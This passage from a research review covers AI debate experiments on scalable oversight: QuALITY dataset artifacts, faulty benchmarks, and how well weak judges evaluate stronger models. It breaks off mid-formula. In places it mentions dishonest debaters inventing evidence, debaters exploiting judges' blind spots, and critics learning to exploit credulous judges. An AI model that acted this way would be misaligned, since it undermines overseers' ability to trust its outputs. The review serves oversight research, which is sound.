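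In consultancy, the judge was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 32.5% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong one, which averages to 65%. Fleming reported the average as 57.5%, apparently by mistake. With the corrected average, debate's advantage over consultancy was 17.5 points, with an interval of about 3 to 32. Consultants defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge accepted 82.5% of their answers overall, so its accuracy could not have been higher than 67.5%.

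Fleming's experiment does not test whether persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, because it used only one level of debater skill and did not select among arguments. Its score of 82.5% is higher than the 76% that Khan's team got with best-of-16, but the interval around Fleming's score runs from about 71% to 94%, so the difference is weak evidence about whether selection helps. Fleming had hoped to use a version of Llama without the usual fine-tuning, which tends to make models honest, but ran into technical problems. Khan and colleagues had acknowledged that debate might not work with deceptive models, a limitation that experiment would have addressed.

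In an online discussion of Khan's paper, a reader objected that its abstract made debate sound more generally useful than one dataset with hidden text could show. A co-author agreed that the abstract needed more caveats and noted that the team had tested the link between debaters' Elo ratings and judges' accuracy only on QuALITY. The co-author hoped that others would look for the link on other tasks, even those where debate did not beat direct answering. If accuracy rose with Elo ratings there too, that would be encouraging, because debate might eventually beat direct answering as debaters improved.

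The New York University experiments showed the same trend with other models and with trained debaters, but they also used QuALITY, so they did not test other kinds of questions. Later tests on mathematics did not show the trend, and experiments in 2026 that trained models on debate with reinforcement learning gave conflicting results.

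## What the QuALITY reading test itself contributes to the results

Most of the gains described so far come from QuALITY. Some features of this dataset, and of how debate researchers use it, make a gain easier to find or change its size. Researchers have measured some of these effects and only suspect others.

### Building the dataset

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted *QuALITY* to have questions that a reader could not answer by skimming. The dataset has 6,737 questions about 381 English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Of these texts, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, and most of those stories are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Another 66 are Slate magazine articles, and the other 30 are also nonfiction. The team shortened about 40% of the Gutenberg stories to fit the length limit.

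The questions came from 22 freelance writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Other people then checked the questions in two ways:

- In the timed check, five people read the question and options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had five more seconds to answer. If most of them got it wrong, the question counted as hard and the writer earned a bonus.
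- In the untimed check, three to five people read the whole text and answered. They also said whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong option was the best "distractor", meaning the most tempting one.

The official answer to each question is the majority vote of the untimed readers and the writer. Pang and colleagues dropped the 12% of questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. About half of the remaining questions are hard. When three new readers answered a sample of questions with the full text, their majority vote matched the official answer 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on hard questions.

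Debate researchers usually filter QuALITY's questions further. Khan and colleagues used only hard questions about Gutenberg stories that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Excluding easy questions tends to lower the score of a judge with no help, and requiring unanimity raises the score of a judge with good evidence, so debate has more room to help than on a typical QuALITY question. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without the story and 92.5% with it, so a perfect debate could have raised its score by about 44 points. Selecting questions this way is sensible for comparing protocols, but the gain is probably larger than it would be on an unselected set.

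### Documented effects

In both debate and consultancy, Khan's model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. It did worst in a further test with arguments alone, where a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily.

Pang and colleagues had already tested how well a model could answer the questions from selected extracts, without any argument. A program picked up to 300 words from the text, choosing the sentences most similar to the correct answer, and a small language model read them and chose an option. The best score was 78.3%. When the program instead chose sentences similar to the question, the best score was 55.4%, on a different set of questions. An honest debater does something like the first search, since it looks for text that supports the correct answer.

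Pang and colleagues concluded that extracts were not enough, because 78.3% was still 15 points below human accuracy. But some of that gap may exist because 2021 models read poorly. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of long-text models, reused 202 QuALITY questions and reported that most QuALITY questions could be solved by extracting paragraphs. To make it less likely that one quotation would settle a debate, Michael and colleagues excluded questions that needed only a sentence or two of the story. In Khan's study, 26% of the human judges' mistakes after debates involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotes.

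The judge also gets help identifying genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues used software that ignores capitals and punctuation, checks whether the quoted words appear in the story in the same order, and marks each quotation as verified or unverified. In the prompt, they told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues used a similar tool, and Michael's team highlighted genuine quotations for their human judges. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

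The software that verifies quotations checks their wording but not their context. If a story contained the sentence "Nobody believed that he took the money", a debater could quote "he took the money" and have it verified. The opponent would then have to supply the missing words. It is unclear how much of debate's gain depends on verification, because the arguments-only test removed both the quotations and the checking. A test that kept the quotations but didn't mark them as verified would measure the effect of verification separately.

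Some questions can be answered without the text because the options contain clues. Pang and colleagues gave several models only the questions and options. The best model, DeBERTaV3-large, had trained on other QuALITY questions and on a larger set of school reading tests, so it could learn what correct answers tend to look like. The table compares its scores with those of the unaided judges in Khan's study.

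| Who answered without the text | Questions | Options | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-large | Full test set | 4 | 43.3% | 25% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | Hard questions | 4 | 38.2% | 25% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Selected hard questions, fiction only | 2 | 48% | 50% |
| Human judges | Selected hard questions, fiction only | 2 | 60% | 50% |

DeBERTaV3-large scored 55.4% with extracts from the text. This was 30 points better than guessing, compared with 18 points better without the extracts, so well over half of its gain over guessing did not require the text. The human baseline is less certain than it looks because its 480 judgments cover only 24 questions, each accounting for about 4% of the baseline. These were not the 47 questions in the main test, so the 28-point human advantage over direct answering compares results on different questions.

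Answer options can help even when a model has the whole text. In *PEARL* (2023), GPT-4 read the full text and chose the right option on 78.7% of 1,000 challenging questions, nearly 10 points more than when it had to write its own answer. Some of that difference may come from how the written answers were marked. When the researchers rearranged the options, GPT-4 was right in all four orders on 68.7% of questions, so some of its correct choices depended on their order.

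The question's writer disagreed with the official answer on about 4% of the original QuALITY questions, and Khan and colleagues excluded these. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, but their debaters still rated the official answer as completely arguable in 10% of ratings and as probably or certainly wrong in another 3%. Michael and colleagues estimated from this that even a very good judge would score only about 92.5%.

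Bad questions were blamed for 13% of judges' mistakes after human debates and 4% after human consultancies. That is about three of the 154 debates and one of the 96 consultancies, so bad questions lowered accuracy by perhaps 2 percentage points in debate and 1 in consultancy. This cannot explain debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy, and may have slightly reduced it.

When a question was ambiguous, the debaters argued about what its writer had probably meant, because the judge's task was to pick the answer the writer had marked as correct. Users with real questions would have no answer key, and would care about what they themselves meant.

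### Suspected effects

**The choice of wrong answer.** Debates usually offer two options, so experimenters must decide which wrong answer to keep. Khan's and Michael's teams used the best distractor, while Kenton's team picked a wrong answer at random. A QuALITY question about a Slate article shows why this could matter. It asks why the author tells a story about his vehicle, and the options are roughly:

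- to talk about how fast he drives
- to make a point about what affects the economy most
- to talk about safe driving speeds
- to make a point about how many things affect unemployment

Someone who has not read the article can probably reject both driving options, because writers usually tell a story like this to make a wider point. The correct answer is the one about the economy, but ruling out the unemployment option requires the article. If the experimenter picks the wrong option at random, this reader will be right every time against either driving option and half the time against unemployment, averaging 83%. If the experimenter always uses the unemployment option, the average is 50%.

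Khan's main experiments would have excluded this question because it is about nonfiction and is not in the hard set. Questions about fiction usually give fewer clues. Another QuALITY question asks for Russell's greatest fear, and a reader without the story has little reason to prefer the correct answer, "being lost and alone", to "losing his mind".

A random wrong answer should raise the direct-answer baseline, which leaves less room for debate to improve accuracy. But it is also harder to defend, which should raise accuracy after debate, so debate's advantage could grow or shrink. Choosing the best distractor is also imprecise, because the untimed readers often disagreed about which option it was (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Running the same debates with each kind of wrong answer would measure the effect directly.

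A model judge might answer questions from memory. The Gutenberg stories have long been free online, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. This does not matter for debaters, who have the text anyway. The questions and answers may also be in training data. Pang and colleagues kept the test-set answers private, so Khan's and Michael's teams both drew their questions from the parts of the dataset with published answers.

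GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without the story, which is good evidence that it could not recall the answers from the questions alone. This is weaker evidence about debates, where quotations might help a judge recognise the story, and it doesn't rule out memory in other models. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the judge scored about 67% without seeing any arguments, which could reflect memory, clues in the options or easier questions.

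A stricter check would give the judge the title and author but no text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tests models on QuALITY questions without the text, and the sample questions in its prompt name the book, the author and the year. Researchers could run a similar check on each new judge before a debate experiment.

### Faults in other datasets

Changing the dataset removes some of these problems and introduces others. Khan and colleagues recommended QuALITY partly because a long story contains quotations that can support either side. On other tests, such as the exam questions in MMLU, models assigned to defend a wrong answer often conceded. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a similar problem in a project where people with no programming experience judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and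 Claude 3 Opus could not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Weak arguments for the wrong answer inflate the judge's accuracy.

Hiding a text from the judge does not guarantee an information gap. Kenton and colleagues included BoolQ among their datasets and let only the debaters read its articles, but they noted that the articles might not be needed to answer the questions.

Elasky and colleagues avoided assigned wrong answers by letting a model propose its own solution, which a judge then had to approve or reject. This works only if the answer key is reliable, and they found that most of the benchmarks they surveyed had either too many wrong labels or too few questions that models still got wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a related post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), lists the benchmarks they abandoned. BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math had unreliable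 labels. ZebraLogic, the original ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves, and HumanEval+ were saturated, meaning models already solved nearly every correctly labelled problem.

Saturation makes label errors more damaging. If a model solves every problem in a dataset but 5% of the labels are wrong, every solution marked incorrect is actually correct, and a critic can match the answer key on those solutions only by criticizing correct work.

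Checking answers against a correct key can also miss faulty reasoning. In one of Elasky's pilot debates on mathematics, the proposer reached the correct final number, but the critic accepted the crucial step of the argument without checking it. Marking only the final answer would count this as a success for the critic.

BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, shows how much a faulty answer key can matter. Each task comes with a written specification and automatic tests, 5.6 on average. One task asks for a series of dates whose length matches the number of days in a range, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January, that suggests ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten. The judge followed the specification and approved both solutions, but they failed the tests, so the judge was marked wrong twice.

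Elasky and colleagues used debates like this one to audit the whole benchmark. A model read each transcript along with the specification, the tests and a reference solution, and flagged possible faults. It flagged 646 tasks (57%), most often because the specification had more than one reasonable reading. The total depends on the model's judgment, but the audit independently found nine of ten faults that users had already reported. After a further review found more weak tests, the team revised 768 tasks in all and excluded four. They ran every proposed test on the reference solution and rejected any test the solution failed.

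In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an earlier, smaller clean-up that found broken tests in 171 tasks and ambiguous specifications in 208. Repairing the benchmark raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points, which is more than many of the differences between protocols that debate experiments are designed to detect.

It is less clear whether faulty tests explain debate's poor results on this benchmark. In the February experiments, judges approved 90% of incorrect solutions after debates between two proposers, compared with 39% after hearing two consultants and 30% after seeing the solutions alone. Elasky and Nakasako attributed this to credulous judges, who heard two confident opponents and assumed that one must be right. The later paper attributes it to faults in the tests and specifications. Some of those approvals may have been correct, as in the example of the dates. However,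 the February post reports the 90% figure for the partly cleaned benchmark, so only the remaining faults could have contributed. Repeating the debates on the fully revised tasks would help settle the question.

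## From hidden stories to mathematics, science and logic questions

Running the same protocol on other questions can show whether debate's gains depend on QuALITY. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with nine datasets and about 5 million model calls. Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout, but it reliably beat direct answering only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Another team reached much the same conclusion in a smaller test on school mathematics.

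### Nine datasets

| Dataset | Questions | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Short stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanations | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| GPQA | As above | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college exams in many subjects | Nothing |
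| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles about invented facts | Nothing |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

Kenton and colleagues gave every question two options, and for two datasets they had to create the wrong one. For GSM8K, they had a model write 32 short Python programs for each problem, ran them, and paired a program that produced the official answer with one that did not. PrOntoQA includes a correct chain of reasoning, so they made a false chain by changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa.

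The two versions of GPQA come closest to a controlled comparison because they use the same questions and differ only in the hidden text. But that text explains the correct answer, so an honest debater can quote the solution, an advantage that few real information gaps would offer.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates lasted three rounds, and at each turn Pro 1.5 wrote four arguments and picked the most persuasive. Debaters could reason privately before arguing, but judges had to answer immediately.

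### Results with assigned answers

This is how each judge did after a debate, compared with answering directly:

| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden text | Five text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The left-hand column extends the finding by Khan and colleagues to new datasets and models. Even there, every judge did best when it could read the text. The same debaters and judges produced both columns, so the change of models since Khan's study cannot explain why the gain disappears in the right-hand column.

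Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the right-hand column. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 a little or not at all. The GPT-3.5 result is fragile, since a standard correction for testing four judges would require a p-value below about 0.0125.

Small samples are not the main reason for the weak result. The five tasks had 128 questions each, or 640 in total. At an accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error on a difference would be about 5 points. It could be smaller because each judge saw the same questions under both conditions. A gain of 28 points, like Khan's, would have been easy to detect. Results for any single dataset are much less precise.

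Only Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was the only judge for MMMU. Its accuracy after debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy when answering directly (p = 0.11). In the main text, Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as significantly worse than the other protocols on this task, but in an appendix they list the task as an exception to debate's advantage over consultancy.

Khan's team had already seen signs of this limit. Kenton and colleagues point out that the earlier paper includes some results on datasets with no hidden text, where debate did no better than direct answering. The judge in those tests was the same model as the debaters, so the results gave little evidence about supervising a stronger system.

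Debate can beat assigned consultancy without improving the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge would get 80% of a set of mathematics questions right alone, and switches to an adviser's answer in 30% of the cases where they disagree. The judge scores 86% with an adviser who defends the correct answer and 56% with one who defends the wrong answer, for an average of 71%. If two debaters on opposite sides are equally persuasive and their effects cancel out, the judge stays at about 80%. Debate then beats consultancy by 9 points but does no better than direct answering. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy was probably a weak baseline for this reason.

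### When the adviser chooses the answer

An AI system in real use would normally argue for the answer it believes. To approximate this, the team selected the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. In debates, they treated the debater arguing for Pro 1.5's own answer as having chosen its side, and its opponent as having been assigned the other. Pro 1.5's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

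Debate no longer clearly outperformed consultancy. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate. Debate did make judges much better at noticing when Pro 1.5 was wrong, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers.

Overall accuracy hides this trade because correct answers are so much more common. If the model is right on a share q of questions, and debate raises the judge's accuracy by g points when the model is wrong and lowers it by l points when the model is right, then

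change in overall accuracy = (1 − q)g − ql

When q, the share of the model's answers that are correct, is 84%, each percentage point of accuracy a judge loses on correct answers cancels more than five points gained on wrong ones. When q is 88%, it cancels more than seven. The better the model, the more a judge gains on this score by agreeing with it. With q at 84%, a judge that accepted every answer would be right 84% of the time, but its verdicts would not help identify the wrong answers.

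Kenton and colleagues suggested that, for training, the judge's ability to notice the stronger model's errors may matter most. Their consultancy judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training on those verdicts could reward a model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers. Debate did better on this measure, including on tasks where it gave no clear gain over direct answering.

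### Stronger debaters

To test whether accuracy rises with persuasiveness, the team rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Pro 1.5, and Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Pro 1.5 judged 512 one-round debates between them, spread evenly over the datasets. (The team used 500 in place of 400 in the Elo formula, so a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 61% instead of 64%.)

On hidden-text tasks, debaters with higher ratings made the judge more accurate. On the other text tasks, ratings and judge accuracy varied less between debaters, with no clear trend. Best-of-4 seemed to raise Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise accuracy. Across all tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters led to slightly higher accuracy, and concluded that Khan's larger effect might not generalize well beyond QuALITY.

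All five debaters were more persuasive when defending correct answers, especially on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. This may not show that the debates helped, because a judge that can already answer the question will favour the correct side however the debate goes. The judge, Pro 1.5, was at least as capable as every debater in this test, so their arguments often gave it little new information. Results were broadly similar with Pro 1.0 as the judge.

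*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a related experiment on TruthfulQA, with a setup modelled on Kenton's. The judge's performance improved with its general capability, while the debaters' performance stayed constant as they became more capable. The paper presents this as promising because it suggests that a specialized judge might withstand very persuasive systems. The result is weaker than Khan's, however, because stronger debaters made Khan's judge more accurate, while here they apparently just did not make the judge less accurate.

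### A second team's test on mathematics

A month after the DeepMind study, Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) published a smaller test, *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, with support from MATS and SPAR, two programmes that train AI safety researchers. They took GSM8K questions and generated 100 wrong answers, each with a false proof, to set against the correct ones. The seven debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Llama 2. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. Each debate had a single round.

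Debate beat assigned consultancy only slightly and did not consistently beat direct answering. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The team calculated the persuasiveness ratings by Kenton's method, from a tournament in which every debater faced every other.

This replicates the DeepMind result with other models and with wrong answers made in a different way, while Khan's result did not extend to mathematics here. But with only 100 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the test could easily miss a benefit of a few points.

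The ratings are also an unreliable guide to the debaters' mathematical ability. GPT-4o ranked last of the seven debaters with both Llama judges, sixth with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge and fifth when GPT-4o was also the judge. The Llama 2 judge ranked Llama 2 13B first, although GPT-4o was surely better at mathematics. Favouritism between related models may explain some of this. The missing trend therefore shows that debaters who won more often did not make judges more accurate, but it leaves open whether debaters who are better at mathematics would.

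In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery changed the gap between debaters and judge by giving tools only to the debaters. This makes the setting more like the hidden-story experiments, because the debaters can obtain results that the judge cannot.

### Why a quotation is easier to judge than a proof

In the hidden-story debates, the judge was missing a fact that the debate supplied. A judge who has never seen a story cannot know what its hero fears most, but can usually answer at once when shown the right sentence.

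In mathematics, by contrast, the judge has to be able to check the reasoning to tell who is right. One GSM8K problem says that Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how many hours 120 pages will take. Suppose one debater argues for 5 hours and the other for 6, assuming that Joy reads 20 pages an hour. The honest debater points out that she reads three times 8, or 24, pages an hour. A judge who can check this can settle the debate, but could probably have solved the problem alone. If the problem is far beyond the judge, the judge won't be able to tell who is right even if the honest debater finds the faulty step and explains it perfectly.

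Debate therefore has most to offer on questions that the judge cannot answer but can check once somebody points to the right place. A simplified model shows how much their number matters. Let s be the share of questions the judge can already answer, c the share it can only check, and n the share it can neither answer nor check. If the judge guesses between two options whenever it is stuck, then

direct-answer accuracy = s + (c + n)/2

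accuracy after an ideal debate = s + c + n/2

and the largest possible advantage over direct answering is c/2. For Khan's judge, which gained 44.5 points from reading the story itself, c would be about 89%. On a mathematics test with s at 60%, c at 10% and n at 30%, the judge would score 80% alone and 85% after an ideal debate. If a persuasive opponent also talked the judge out of one in ten of the answers it knew, its score would fall to 79%, slightly worse than with no debate. That is one way to get the pattern in Kenton's right-hand column, including the judges that debate made worse.

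Kenton's team also read 24 debates in which Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge chose wrongly because it made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, as the 2018 proposal requires, but the judge failed to use the refutation. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often a good refutation succeeds.

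The 12 failures on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading. In two cases the honest debater argued badly, and in two others the judge was inattentive and let the dishonest debater focus it on part of the question. One failure was due to a logical error, and the last question could not be settled without outside information. A hidden text would have helped with that last question, and perhaps with some of the ambiguous ones, but not with the logical error.

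More reasoning will not help judges much if they cannot check it. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, even though debaters can answer each other in the later rounds. Letting the judge reason step by step before answering either had no effect or made the judge less accurate. This is surprising, since checking an argument should require some reasoning. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters.

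The two gaps can overlap. A science question can depend on one missing fact, and a debater who recalls it has an information advantage even though nobody has hidden a text. But the judge then has no software to confirm the fact, and the other debater can invent a different one.

### Untrained debaters and old models

Defenders of debate can reply that both teams only prompted existing models instead of training them to debate, and that those models are now several generations old. Kenton and colleagues raised the first point themselves and remained optimistic about debate. They added that developers train models far more to answer questions directly than to judge debates, so a judge trained for the task might do better.

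The reply is fair, but not all of these limitations made debate look worse. The models were trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods, a problem similar to the weak arguments that ended the project in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. Debate could be less useful on these tasks if the models argued more convincingly for false answers.

Arnesen and colleagues showed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training helped on reading comprehension, but their debaters could also quote from a story hidden from the judge. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics. When the first debater's solution was wrong, learning to convince the judge of the true solution was considerably harder for the second debater than learning to point out mistakes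 or exploit the judge's blind spots. They concluded that this limits how effective debate can be. Training may therefore improve the arguments while the judge's ability to evaluate them still limits the results.

Newer models alone did not make debate reliably better than consultancy either. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let debaters propose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either protocol. Some of the coding tests were faulty, as the previous section described, but debate also failed on reasoning problems. A few months later, Elasky and colleagues found that using a proposer and a critic improved on open consultancy for problems the judge could see in full, but only with some pairs of models.

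Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also examine the limits of debate in ordinary language in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The formal results assume a judge who can reliably check the last step in dispute. A debate in ordinary language is not guaranteed to reach such a step, and on Kenton's logic puzzles a judge could still get the step wrong when the debate did reach it.

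## How debate's advantage shrinks as the judge gets stronger

A judge that can already tell whether an answer is right has little to learn from a debate about it. Elasky and colleagues measured this by giving the same debates to a weaker and a stronger judge. Both did equally well after reading the debates, but the stronger judge did much better without them, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points with the weaker judge to 3 with the stronger one. Very weak judges may also gain little, because they cannot tell whether a criticism is correct.

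### Marking a proposed answer

Elasky and colleagues had one model, the proposer, write a solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed and why. Each then made two speeches, and a weaker judge from the same model family marked the solution right or wrong. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so the gap between it and the debaters was in reasoning ability. The protocol is less adversarial than the 2018 game because the critic may agree and both models can win.

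The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution in two speeches with no critic. In a second baseline, the judge saw the solution but no speeches. This is easier for the judge than direct answering, where the judge would have to solve the problem itself.

The team used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where it must match a hidden grid exactly. Most of the proposed solutions were correct, so accuracy would have rewarded a judge for approving everything. The team instead calculated a separate score, called F1, for each of the two verdicts:

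F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "incorrect", a hit is a wrong solution the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct solution it rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution it approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. If 74% of solutions are correct and a judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 74% but its macro-F1 is about 0.43. In the results below, one point means 0.01 of macro-F1.

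| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Debate's advantage over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
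| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, although the first gain fell to about 7 points with a simpler judge prompt. The last two results are precise enough that an advantage of more than 3 to 5 points would probably have shown up.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Wrong approvals, as a share of all solutions, were 7 to 10 percentage points lower than after consultancy, and wrong rejections hardly changed. On the puzzles, for example, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected 21% of solutions and wrongly approved 16% when it judged without speeches. Hearing only the proposer's defence cut wrong rejections to 2.5% but raised wrong approvals to 28%. When it also heard a critic, wrong approvals fell to 18.5% and wrong rejections stayed low.

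### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at marking solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the next table, errors are the share of all solutions that the judge or critic marked wrongly. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

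| Debater and judge | Judge's errors, no speeches | Critic's errors | Judge's errors after debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 22% | 11% | 12% | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 8% | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 19% | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 17% | 20% | 17% | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 22% | 67%, 53% |

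In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's error rate was 11 to 15 percentage points lower than the judge's error rate without speeches. In the other two, the critic was about as accurate as the judge or slightly worse.

A critic can help only if it checks solutions better than the judge does. Models are usually better at checking solutions than at finding them, and this was true of all five debaters, which solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly marked 76% to 91% of the solutions. That doesn't ensure that a critic will help, because the judge also has the easier job of checking.

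Both conditions are met in a programming problem that asks for a program to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With no speeches, the judge worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have rejected that request.

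Elasky and colleagues contrast this with a failure by gpt-oss-20B. The critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Claude Opus labeled whether each judge had done its own checking, and no human verified the labels, although a drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be due to chance. More importantly, both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so even if gpt-oss-20B had checked every claim, it might have gained little from a critic that made more errors than it did.

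The successful judges may also have relied on the critic more than the checking rates suggest. Their scores after debate were within about 3 points of the critic's own score, as they would be if the judges had copied its verdicts. In June 2026 the team reported that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and suspected that they often accepted its verdict without checking it. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Copying works well if the critic is honest and competent, but a critic in training could learn to exploit a judge that always agrees with it.

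### Giving the same debates to a stronger judge

The five pairings differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the judge's ability. For a more controlled test, Elasky and colleagues took the code debates by Qwen3.5-122B and replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself. They kept every solution and speech the same and reran only the verdicts. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| What the judge saw | 35B judge | 122B judge | Change |
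|---|---|---|---|
| Solution, no speeches | 0.661 | 0.801 | +0.140 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 | +0.113 |
| Solution and the critic's opening statement | 0.846 | 0.847 | +0.001 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 | +0.004 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy can shrink because debate gets worse or because consultancy gets better. Here,

change in advantage = change in debate − change in consultancy = 0.004 − 0.113 = −0.109

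Debate's advantage shrank entirely because consultancy improved. Debate's score also rose slightly. Using unrounded scores, Elasky and colleagues put the advantage at 0.140 with the weaker judge and 0.033 with the stronger one (95% interval 0.008 to 0.058). Whether the 0.033 advantage is real depends partly on the judge's prompt, which a later section covers.

Debate's score probably stayed flat because the critic's ability limited it. Based on its error rates, the critic's own verdicts would score about 0.86. The 35B judge scored 0.66 with no speeches, about 0.20 below the critic, and reading the critic's opening statement raised its score by 0.185. The 122B judge started at 0.80, only about 0.06 below the critic, and the same statement raised its score by 0.046. The statement closed most of the gap for both judges, but the stronger judge had less to gain because it started closer to the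 critic.

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether or not they saw the rebuttals. Debate's benefit in this setting therefore came mostly from one independent critique.

The weaker judge with a critique also did better than the stronger judge without one, by 0.846 to 0.801. The critic was the stronger model, Qwen3.5-122B, so a developer would still need that model. But the result is encouraging for cases where the stronger model can't be trusted to make the final judgment, provided that its critiques remain honest.

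This test had only two judges, and the stronger one was the same model as the debaters, so supervision by that judge was no longer weak. The team tried a similar replacement with the smaller Qwen pairing, but the new judge often got stuck repeating itself, and they did not report the results.

### Why a very weak judge may gain little

If debate's advantage simply shrank as the judge improved, the weakest judges would gain the most. A simplified model shows why they may not. Let J be the judge's score with no speeches, C the critic's score, and u the share of the difference that the judge picks up from the debate. Then

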